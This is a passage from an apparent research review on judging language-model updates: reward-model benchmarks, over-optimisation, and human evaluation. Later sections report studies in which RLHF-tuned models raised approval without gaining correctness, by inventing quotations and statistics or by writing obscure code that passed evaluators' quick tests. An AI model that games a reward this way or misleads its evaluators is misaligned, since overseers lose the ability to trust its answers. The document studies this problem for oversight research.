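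Another advantage of regression for judging updates is that its scores stay close to the 0–4 scale, so a 3 still means roughly "mostly helpful". The combined model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Bradley–Terry training also leaves an arbitrary offset in the scores for each prompt. The offset cancels out when two versions answer the same prompt, but it prevents a developer from setting one pass mark for every prompt. The most accurate reward model in the test was therefore poorly suited to estimating an acceptability rate.

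### Specialists, languages and new labels

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was much larger, with preferences on 40,476 pairs of answers from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Its annotators were also more expert. They needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience for programming, and fluency for other languages. The data cover 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages.

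The researchers also tied the strength of a preference to the helpfulness ratings. "Slightly better" now meant a gap of 0 to 1 points, "better" 1 to 2, and "much better" at least 2. Annotators could choose "neither response is valid" only if both answers scored 1 or 2 out of 5, and a single such vote removed the pair from the dataset. These rules make the labels easier to interpret, but they make the preferences a weaker check on the ratings because the two have to match. The researchers also shortened the written reasons to at most 50 words.

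Annotators had to judge the overall effect of an answer's mistakes rather than count them. In the guidelines' example, one answer correctly says that Spain won the Euro 2024 football tournament but gives the wrong date and city. This answer is rated better than one that gets the date and city right but names England as the winner. A developer who compared two model versions by counting errors would choose the wrong one here.

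Scale AI's annotators, who handled English and programming, often chose "better", while those from a second company, Translated, gave more cautious judgements on other languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A developer who saw an update win by smaller margins in Korean than in English could not tell whether the update had helped less in Korean or the Korean annotators were more cautious.

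Answer length also affected the reward models trained on each group's data to different degrees. In results from May 2025, a reward model trained on the English and programming data picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. The accuracy of a model trained on the multilingual data fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

Programmers had to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked, so their labels did not measure correctness alone. A reward model trained only on their judgements scored 54.8% in May 2025 on the coding part of JudgeBench, a test in which only correctness counts and guessing would score 50%. The researchers think the mismatch in criteria is a likely cause. If a developer used the same instructions to test an update, the updated model could win by writing tidier code, even if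 that code failed more often.

Other datasets keep information that NVIDIA's procedure loses by averaging. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, which has four judgements per pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and could call a tie, which they did in about 26% of judgements. A developer can use labels like these to check whether experts and crowdworkers disagree about an update. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that datasets should always include individual judgements, and notes that HelpSteer2 was first published with only averages and had individual judgements added later.

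Some datasets collect other kinds of judgement. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), annotators wrote criteria for each prompt, and three people then chose the answer that better met them, so the reason for a preference comes before the choice. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) pairs answers that experts accepted with answers they rejected. Unlike an ordinary preference, each pair records that one answer was acceptable and the other wasn't. But a reward model can't learn from such pairs alone which of two acceptable answers is better.

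Training on inferred preferences can make a model worse. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared HelpSteer3 with SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. Models trained on HelpSteer3 improved steadily as the researchers spent more on data, but those trained on SHP performed worse than before training in every model family, probably because a Reddit score also reflects humour, visibility and the habits of a community.

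## RewardBench 2: whether reward-model accuracy predicts a better model

NVIDIA's researchers compared their HelpSteer2 reward models mainly by accuracy, meaning how often a reward model gave the better of two fixed answers the higher score. A developer about to tune a language model wants to know whether training against the reward model will produce a better language model. Finding out takes a full training run and an evaluation of the result, while measuring accuracy takes minutes, so most developers measure accuracy and hope that it predicts how training will turn out. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, describe the link between accuracy and training results as under-explored. A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a good result often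 doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder accuracy test for reward models and examined what its scores predict. The scores predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well. For reinforcement learning, they were useful for ruling out very bad reward models but were almost no help in choosing among decent ones.

### One right answer and three wrong ones

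RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so they don't overlap with the tests developers run on the tuned models.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no false statement |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys an added rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
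| Maths | 183 | It reaches the right result |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a written standard requires |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a similar one |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers |

The labelling method depends on the domain. Two language models had to agree on whether an answer was factually accurate, programs checked whether answers followed the added rules, and the researchers checked every maths and safety item by hand. The safety labels reflect the designers' standard as well as the facts. In one example, the correct answer refuses to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun, although some people would prefer an answer that explains it.

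In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and gets the point only if the correct answer scores highest. Guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% on pairs. A reward model that judges 90% of pairs correctly would get 73% of these items right if its errors were independent (0.9³). Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in *RMB*, where GPT-4o chose correctly in about 82% of pairs on helpfulness but picked the best of several answers 64% of the time. Choosing among several answers also tracked downstream results better than judging pairs did.

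The Ties domain tests the gaps between a reward model's scores when a question has several right answers. If the question asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score "red" and "green" above "brown", and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the right ones. Scores of 9 for red, 3 for green and 1 for brown put the answers in an acceptable order, but a language model trained on them would learn to answer "red" every time.

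### Best-of-16 sampling

The first downstream test used Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model without preference tuning, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. Across the reward models, the selected answers' average benchmark performance had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

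A strong correlation is unsurprising, because picking the best of 16 answers is nearly the same task as picking the best of four. The correlation also depends on the model that writes the answers. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models and found that too many of their 16 answers were already correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation of 0.87 is therefore weak evidence of how much a better reward model would help a developer whose language model is already good at these tests.

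### Seventeen runs of reinforcement learning

In the second test, the researchers trained the same Tülu model against each of 17 reward models, using a common reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO limits how much the language model changes at each step, and the updated model then writes new answers for the next step.

In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained. Training is on-policy if it uses answers the policy has just written, and off-policy if the answers come from an earlier version or another model. Malik and colleagues extend these terms to reward models, calling a reward model on-policy if it was built from the same line of models as the policy, and off-policy otherwise. Their on-policy reward models started from versions of Tülu 3 8B, and their off-policy ones from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also set apart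 two reward models that started from Tülu but were trained only on the Skywork dataset, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine on-policy, decent to good | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three on-policy, weak | 41.4, 22.1, 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Three off-policy | 72.6, 72.1, 69.5 | 56.4, 55.7, 54.7 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 |
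| Two with Skywork data only | 67.1, 65.8 | 50.0, 49.2 | 57.0, 58.5 |

The last column is an average over nine tests, and the untuned model's average was 54.1. This column isn't comparable with the best-of-16 column, which covers a different set of tests.

The first nine reward models have benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, a range much larger than the sampling error of a little over one point. All nine PPO results lie within 1.2 points of each other, and the best, 60.7, came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5. The correlation between benchmark and PPO scores is about −0.26, which for so few models is no evidence of a relationship either way. Two of the nine had the same listed starting model, data and settings, but their PPO results still differed by 0.8 points, so most of the 1.2-point range is probably noise.

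The researchers trained the three weak reward models on data in which they had deliberately reversed preferences. One scored 22.1, slightly worse than guessing, and left the policy's score unchanged. Another scored 6.1, so it nearly always favoured a wrong answer, and the policy's score fell to 38.0. Adding these three to the other nine raises the correlation to 0.88. That figure comes almost entirely from reward models that nobody would use, but a developer who saw only the figure might put effort into gaining a few more points of accuracy.

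The off-policy group is more worrying. All three of its reward models score higher on the benchmark than any on-policy reward model and are the best three at best-of-16, but their PPO results are far below those of the first group. The last five reward models in the table rank in the same order on the benchmark and at best-of-16, and in the reverse order after PPO. Five runs are too few to make much of that reversal, and two of them again shared the same listed settings but finished 1.3 points apart. The drop from about 60 to between 54.5 and 58.5 is harder to dismiss, and a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model did not remove it.

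The reason for the drop is uncertain. The two lines of models are closely related, since both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the line of models they started from, which may mean that each judges unfamiliar answers less well. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

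These results also depend on RewardBench 2's choice to report the best intermediate version from each PPO run. A policy that improved and then got worse would therefore appear only at its peak.

### Human votes on nine tuned models

Those nine tests measure skills, not whether people would prefer the tuned models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, with a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine well-known reward models scored all the answers. For each prompt, each reward model's highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and an answer of random rank became the rejected one. They used DPO to tune one copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. In September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine tuned models and three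 unaltered ones.

The original Llama had a rating of 1178. Five of the tuned models scored higher, and the best reached 1216, equivalent to a 55% win rate against the original. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176. The confidence intervals are about 10 points either way, so these lower scores probably reflect no change rather than harm. Their developers could still have believed the models had improved, because each had completed training with a well-regarded reward model.

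The best predictor of these ratings was accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 Arena votes, with a correlation of 0.77. With nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.77 is probably too high because it was the highest among the many measures the researchers compared. The test votes and the final votes came from the same website, so a reward model that had learned Arena visitors' preference for long answers would do well on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, this correlation fell slightly, while the correlations for tests of correctness did not change.

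Other measures did worse. A reward model's success in reproducing Arena's ranking of 20 chatbots was almost unrelated to the tuned models' ratings, so a reward model that compares chatbots well can still be a poor choice for tuning one. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, partly because the researchers chose reward models that already did well on it, and small differences among top scorers are often noise. A reward model's results on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average did. The researchers suggest that tuning exploits any weak area.

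They also warn that they tested only one starting model and only DPO. Here, DPO trained the model on a fixed set of answers that Llama wrote before tuning, so the model could not find new answers that the reward model overrated, as it could with PPO.

### Rare errors and uneven gaps

An accuracy test counts a reward model's errors on a fixed set of answers, but optimisation searches for answers with high scores, including ones the reward model overrates. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers have a flaw that wrongly earns them the highest possible score. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw would barely lower measured accuracy. But if the system samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will return a flawed answer 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶). With 100 samples, the figure is 63%. Reinforcement learning can raise the rate further by making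 flawed answers more common.

Accuracy also ignores the size of score gaps, which training does not. In the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

e^(score gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Malik and colleagues mostly used β = 0.05. Take ten prompts, each with one good and one bad answer that the model initially gives equally often. The reward model puts the good answer ahead by 0.01 on nine prompts and the bad answer ahead by 0.2 on the tenth, so its accuracy is 90%. On the nine prompts, training raises the share of good answers from 50% to 55%. On the tenth, it lowers the share to 2%. The overall share of good answers falls very slightly, to 49.7%.

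Small gaps between a reward model's scores can also slow learning, even when every ranking is right. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and others, who found that the result of training depends not only on the reward model's accuracy but also on how much its scores vary across a policy's answers to the same prompt.

### The reward rises while quality falls

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the reward keeps rising but true quality falls. Researchers had often seen it but had not measured it carefully, because tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000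 of them. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which says how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold score was close to

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

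reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

In these formulas, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that improvement. This β is unrelated to the penalty above. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β) and then declines. The following curve uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration.

| Answers sampled (n) | d | Change in gold score |
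|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score keeps rising as n grows, because a larger sample can raise the highest score but never lower it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence that the formula holds beyond the data used to choose it.

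Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same gain, so developers can't use a KL limit from one method for the other. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

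Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal curves, the share of any gain in reward that is real will be

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the two variances are equal, a 2-point rise in reward means an average rise of 1 point in quality. Average quality would fall only if there were another kind of error, such as the rare overrated flaw in the example above.

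Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the possible gain. In their mathematical model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. With few comparisons, moving further from the starting model brings no extra benefit and risks over-optimisation. The returns on data are also poor. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies log M by about 1.6, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 25%.

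The formula greatly simplifies by assuming that the quality of possible answers follows a normal curve and that answers are independent of one another, but it still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. As in the 2022 experiments, though, a reward model took the place of people. A developer can't use either set of curves to tell where human approval will peak in a particular run.

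### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write out their reasons before choosing an answer. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines those reasons. In its example, a user froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly picks the first answer but gives the bullet points as its reason. An accuracy test gives full credit for this choice, even though a language model trained against the reward model may learn to write bullet points.

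The researchers compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model against each one. The reward rose steadily in both runs. Average performance on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B but got worse with RRM-32B.

To measure the quality of the reasons, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and judge whether the reward model's explanation matched it. On HelpSteer3, where the reference combined human annotators' comments, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices had reasons that did not match it, compared with 59% for RRM-32B. Rewarding a model only for correct choices can make this worse. Such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of its correct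 choices with mismatched reasons to 46.9%.

The R-Align method rewards a choice only if both the choice and the reasons are right. Training a language model against R-Align's 14-billion-parameter reward model raised its average on eight tests from 53.9 to 61.7, compared with 59.4 when the reward model had learned from choices alone. Nearly all of the gain came from conversational tests that use a language model as judge. Results on the three maths and science tests fell slightly.

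The headline result is a set of correlations between the reward models' benchmark scores and the average performance of the language models they trained.

| Benchmark | Correct choice | Correct choice and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 0.220 | 0.963 |

The evidence for checking reasons as well as choices appears to rest on seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the contrast. Without it, the published scores for the other six give correlations on HelpSteer3 of about 0.81 for correct choices and 0.90 when the reasons must match as well. On RewardBench 2 the figures are about 0.66 and 0.81. Checking reasons still gives the higher correlation, but with six models the difference could easily be due to chance. The RRM-32B run shows that accuracy can miss a serious problem, but a single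 run can't show how often this happens.

The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and judged the matches, and two of the seven reward models had trained on explanations from the same source. In a check of 53 cases, people mostly agreed with Gemini's verdicts about whether the reasons matched. But there may be more than one good reason to choose the same answer, so matching Gemini's explanation is not quite the same as reasoning soundly. A reward model's written reasons also may not reveal what produced its choice.

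### Six reward models and individual tastes

A reward model can also be accurate about what people in general like and still fail a particular user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both answers are generally good but only one covers what a specific user wanted to know. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in at most 76% of pairs in any subject area. With a list of what the user wanted, it scored 98% to 99%.

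The researchers used six other reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO, and a language model judged whether the resulting answers met each user's needs. They describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of these results. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, but with six models it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. They also report NDCG scores, which give most weight to the top of a ranking, of 0.92 and 0.93. A random order of six models would average 0.70, and identifying the best model and ordering the other five at random would average 0.94. The high NDCG scores therefore show little more than that the most accurate of the six also did best downstream.

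Among the five reward models below the most accurate one, accuracy predicted downstream performance poorly. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six, and close to chance in one subject area, but came second in both downstream tests. InternLM2-20B was much more accurate but came last in both. Using it for best-of-16 sampling raised the language model's average score from 0.136 to 0.179, while using it for PPO lowered the score from the same baseline to 0.077. Over-optimisation is a likely explanation, because Ma and colleagues ran PPO with no KL penalty on a very small language model, but they did not test for it.

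### A higher reward after an update

If the reward model used to train an update also grades it, a higher score shows only that the training algorithm increased the reward as intended. A flat reward suggests a fault in the training run. Lai and colleagues saw the reward rise both when the language model improved and when it got worse, so a developer can't tell from the rise alone whether the model has improved.

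High reward-model accuracy before training doesn't show that the updated model is better either, because it was measured on answers that existed before the update, and the updated model generates new ones. The developer could collect human judgements on the new answers and measure the reward model's accuracy again, but those judgements would directly show whether people prefer the updated model to the old one.

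A second reward model is a cheaper check and can catch the first one's errors if it doesn't share them. But if both were trained on the same annotators' judgements, they probably share any bias toward length or confident wording, so a rise in both scores would be weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

Developers can learn more by saving several versions during training and testing each one with people, and with programs where a task has a checkable answer. If the reward rises from one version to the next while these results fall, training has probably passed the point where the model was at its best. The best-scoring version then needs fresh judgements, as does the best of the variants that companies test on Chatbot Arena. Checkable tasks matter even when human judgements are plentiful, because tuning can teach a model to give wrong answers that people find convincing.

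## Reading and programming tasks where approval rose and correctness did not

Testing whether tuning makes wrong answers more convincing requires tasks with known right answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on a reading task and a programming task. In all three experiments, people approved the tuned model's answers more often, although the answers were hardly more often correct. Critics later found serious faults in the training that weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but the experiments still show that approval can be a very poor measure of an update.

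### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose one and wrote an argument for it. The programming task used difficult coding problems from the APPS dataset. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every official test. Problems had 34 tests on average.

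Both starting models had 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them on example solutions and then tuned them with PPO, using a different reward in each experiment:

- a task-specific reward model for reading, which had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments
- a general reward model for reading, which had learned from Chatbot Arena votes
- an automatic reward for programming, which a program earned by passing the two easiest official tests

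The programming reward imitates how people check code in a hurry. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The reward correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators were probably better than a typical crowd, because the researchers had trained a larger group and removed people who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. The researchers also paid more for correct verdicts. Evaluators did not know which version had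 written an answer, and they stated, in steps of 25%, how confident they were that it was correct. Confidence above 50% counted as approval.

### More approval and more mistakes

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

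Each experiment covered 250 questions, so the difference between two approval rates has a standard error of about 4.5 points. It may be larger because the researchers sampled some kinds of question more heavily than others and reweighted the results. The rise in programming is clear, but the 6-point rise in reading could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that evaluators became less accurate is stronger. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first reading experiment, 76% in the second and 90% in programming. The average increase was statistically significant in all three experiments, though only barely in programming, which had ten evaluators. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance when judging the tuned model's answers.

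The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions got wrong, so it doesn't depend on which questions each version failed. Their sampling plan implies about 100 such questions per experiment and a standard error of roughly 7 points for each increase, so the increases are about 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Each question in the reading task had only one wrong option, so when both versions were wrong, they gave the same answer and differed only in their arguments. In the first experiment, the new arguments raised approval of these wrong answers from 41% to 65%.

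Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the update as before. Readers used their full three minutes on both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. In the reading task, this training improved the model's choice of answers but not its arguments, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who relied on approval would have chosen the more persuasive models over the more accurate ones.

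### How the tuned models convinced people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the tuned version's was more convincing. Asked about the effect of moving funds towards open-access journals, both wrongly answered that publishers would receive more money. The original gave a vague argument about subscriptions, while the tuned version added made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator accepted the tuned version's answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In other cases, the tuned version quoted real fragments of the passage that appeared to support the wrong option.

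The original model's mistakes were also easier to spot. It sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, or made an obvious error of cause and effect. The tuned model's arguments were more consistent, and their errors were subtler. Hosking and colleagues had used a hidden instruction to make answers more assertive, but in this study the change came from training.

Tuning also removed clues that helped evaluators find mistakes in programs. For one problem, the original program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the tuned model's program passed 26.8%, so both were incorrect. The original put its main check in a separate function, where evaluators could easily find the mistake, and it tended to fail the first test they wrote. The tuned model's program used complicated loops and conditions that evaluators could not follow, so they relied on their own tests and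 approved the program when it passed them all.

Another problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to every customer in a queue. The original model's program looked back at the two previous customers without checking that there were two, an error that experienced programmers spot quickly. The tuned model's program had no such obvious error and passed all five of an evaluator's tests, but it was still wrong.

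These results can arise without a model intending to mislead anyone. The programming task rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and PPO made such programs more common. Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for unintended. It goes further than ordinary over-optimisation because the wrong answers fool people as well as the reward model.

### Why judging answers singly did not help

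These evaluators judged each answer on its own against a definite standard, which avoids some of the problems with comparisons. Their judgements were still misleading because people approve answers based on whether they look correct.

The approval rate combines three quantities. If c is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and f the false-positive rate, then

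approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

An update can therefore raise approval by raising f alone. The table gives an invented example in which correctness stays the same.

| | Old version | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (c) | 50% | 50% |
| Approval of correct answers (t) | 60% | 65% |
| Approval of wrong answers (f) | 40% | 55% |
| Overall approval | 50% | 60% |

A developer who knows t and f can work backwards to correctness:

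c = (approval − f) / (t − f)

With the update's own rates, the formula gives (60 − 55) / (65 − 55), or 50%, which is right. But if the developer used the values of t and f measured on the old version, it would give (60 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 100%, and the update would appear to be correct every time. As with the planted mistakes described earlier, the developer has to measure evaluators' error rates separately for each version.

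Even with the right rates, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the approval rate when evaluators can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In this example, a one-point error in the update's approval rate would move its estimated correctness by ten points. The developer also needs questions with known answers to measure t and f, but human judges are most needed where such questions are scarce.

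Comparisons would probably have been misleading too. Under the quality-and-threshold model, an increase in approval of wrong answers from 41.0% to 65.1% means that their perceived quality rose by about 0.62 standard deviations. If the perceived qualities of the two versions' answers are independent, the tuned version would win

Φ(0.62 / √2) ≈ 67%

of comparisons between two wrong answers. Wen and colleagues did not ask for comparisons, so this is only a prediction. Seeing the arguments side by side might have exposed some of the invented evidence, but it would also have made the better-written argument stand out.

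### Faults in the reading experiments

The most serious criticism came in December 2025 from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they later presented at the conference that had published the original work. They examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage. A reward model whose input is only a question, two options and an argument can score how plausible the argument sounds, but has almost no basis for scoring whether it is true.

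The language model also usually received only a small part of the passage, because the code cut each prompt to a few hundred tokens and the passages averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The language model therefore usually had to guess, and it could earn more reward only by defending its guess more persuasively.

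When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. They also noticed that the tuned model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases. Counting the letters would have revealed that something was wrong, but evaluators who saw one answer at a time had no reason to suspect it.

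They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage made a large difference. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model, the prompts or both.

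Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because people who supervise models in practice can't check long documents either. An appendix table in their paper shows that the reward models' inputs didn't include the passage, although a reader could easily miss it. The defence is reasonable for a study of what flawed supervision can do, but it is less convincing as a reason to call the method a standard RLHF pipeline, since a developer who wanted correct answers would not knowingly hide the passage from both models.

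Chandna and colleagues' criticism is itself limited, because they retested only one of the three experiments and had no people judge the answers. A model that is right 72% of the time may still be more convincing when it is wrong, so their result doesn't show that the false-positive rate would have stayed the same. The programming experiment was also flawed because its code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if it explained most of the effect.

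A different objection applies to the programming reward. The researchers designed it to imitate their own evaluators' habits, so it is not very surprising that the tuned programs got past those evaluators. Real developers do something similar when they train a reward model on the same kind of judgement they later use for testing, but they seldom base the reward on two easy tests alone.

The faults make the result more worrying in one respect for someone judging an update. The reading model had been trained without the text it was supposed to read, a mistake that human evaluation should catch, yet approval still went up.

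Other evidence suggests the problem does not depend on missing passages. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating of 5, a large increase over the original model. These ratings were also absolute. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements also became more common in a marketplace setting.

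### More time, practice and AI assistance

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits or the help that evaluators received. More time would presumably have let people find some of the invented quotations and write harder tests, but it does not guarantee better judgement. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), researching a model's long answers online made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

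In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a chatbot that they knew was usually right. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question. Talking to the chatbot raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot alone scored 75%. Participants were more accurate on questions the chatbot had got wrong when they first read arguments for both possible answers, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

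Someone who accepted all of the chatbot's answers would have scored 75% without catching any errors. Assistance that works mainly by increasing evaluators' trust in the AI can therefore raise their overall accuracy and still be useless for testing an update.

The form of assistance matters a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But people outperformed the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers tested nine kinds of assistance on those sentences.

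The most effective assistance was showing people the AI's search results and selected evidence. When the AI's own verdict was right, this raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% they scored alone. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The best overall system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. It reached 91.3% accuracy, better than people or the AI alone.

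In a later round, people from the same pool scored 82.7% without help, probably because they had practised, although weaker participants may also have dropped out. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Training evaluators may therefore be more useful than giving them an assistant, at least for checking single facts.

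People find it harder to add anything when the AI is much stronger than they are. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared members of the public with GPT-5-mini on nine sets of questions. On difficult QuALITY questions, the majority answer from people was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the model. Across the eight sets in the main analysis, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's stated confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. Combining people's answers with the model's raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably.

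Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. People became 17.4 points more accurate when the model's top answer was right. When it was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini is well behind the best current models, so the gap between AI and the public has probably widened since. But the participants were not experts, and experts might do much better on specialist questions.

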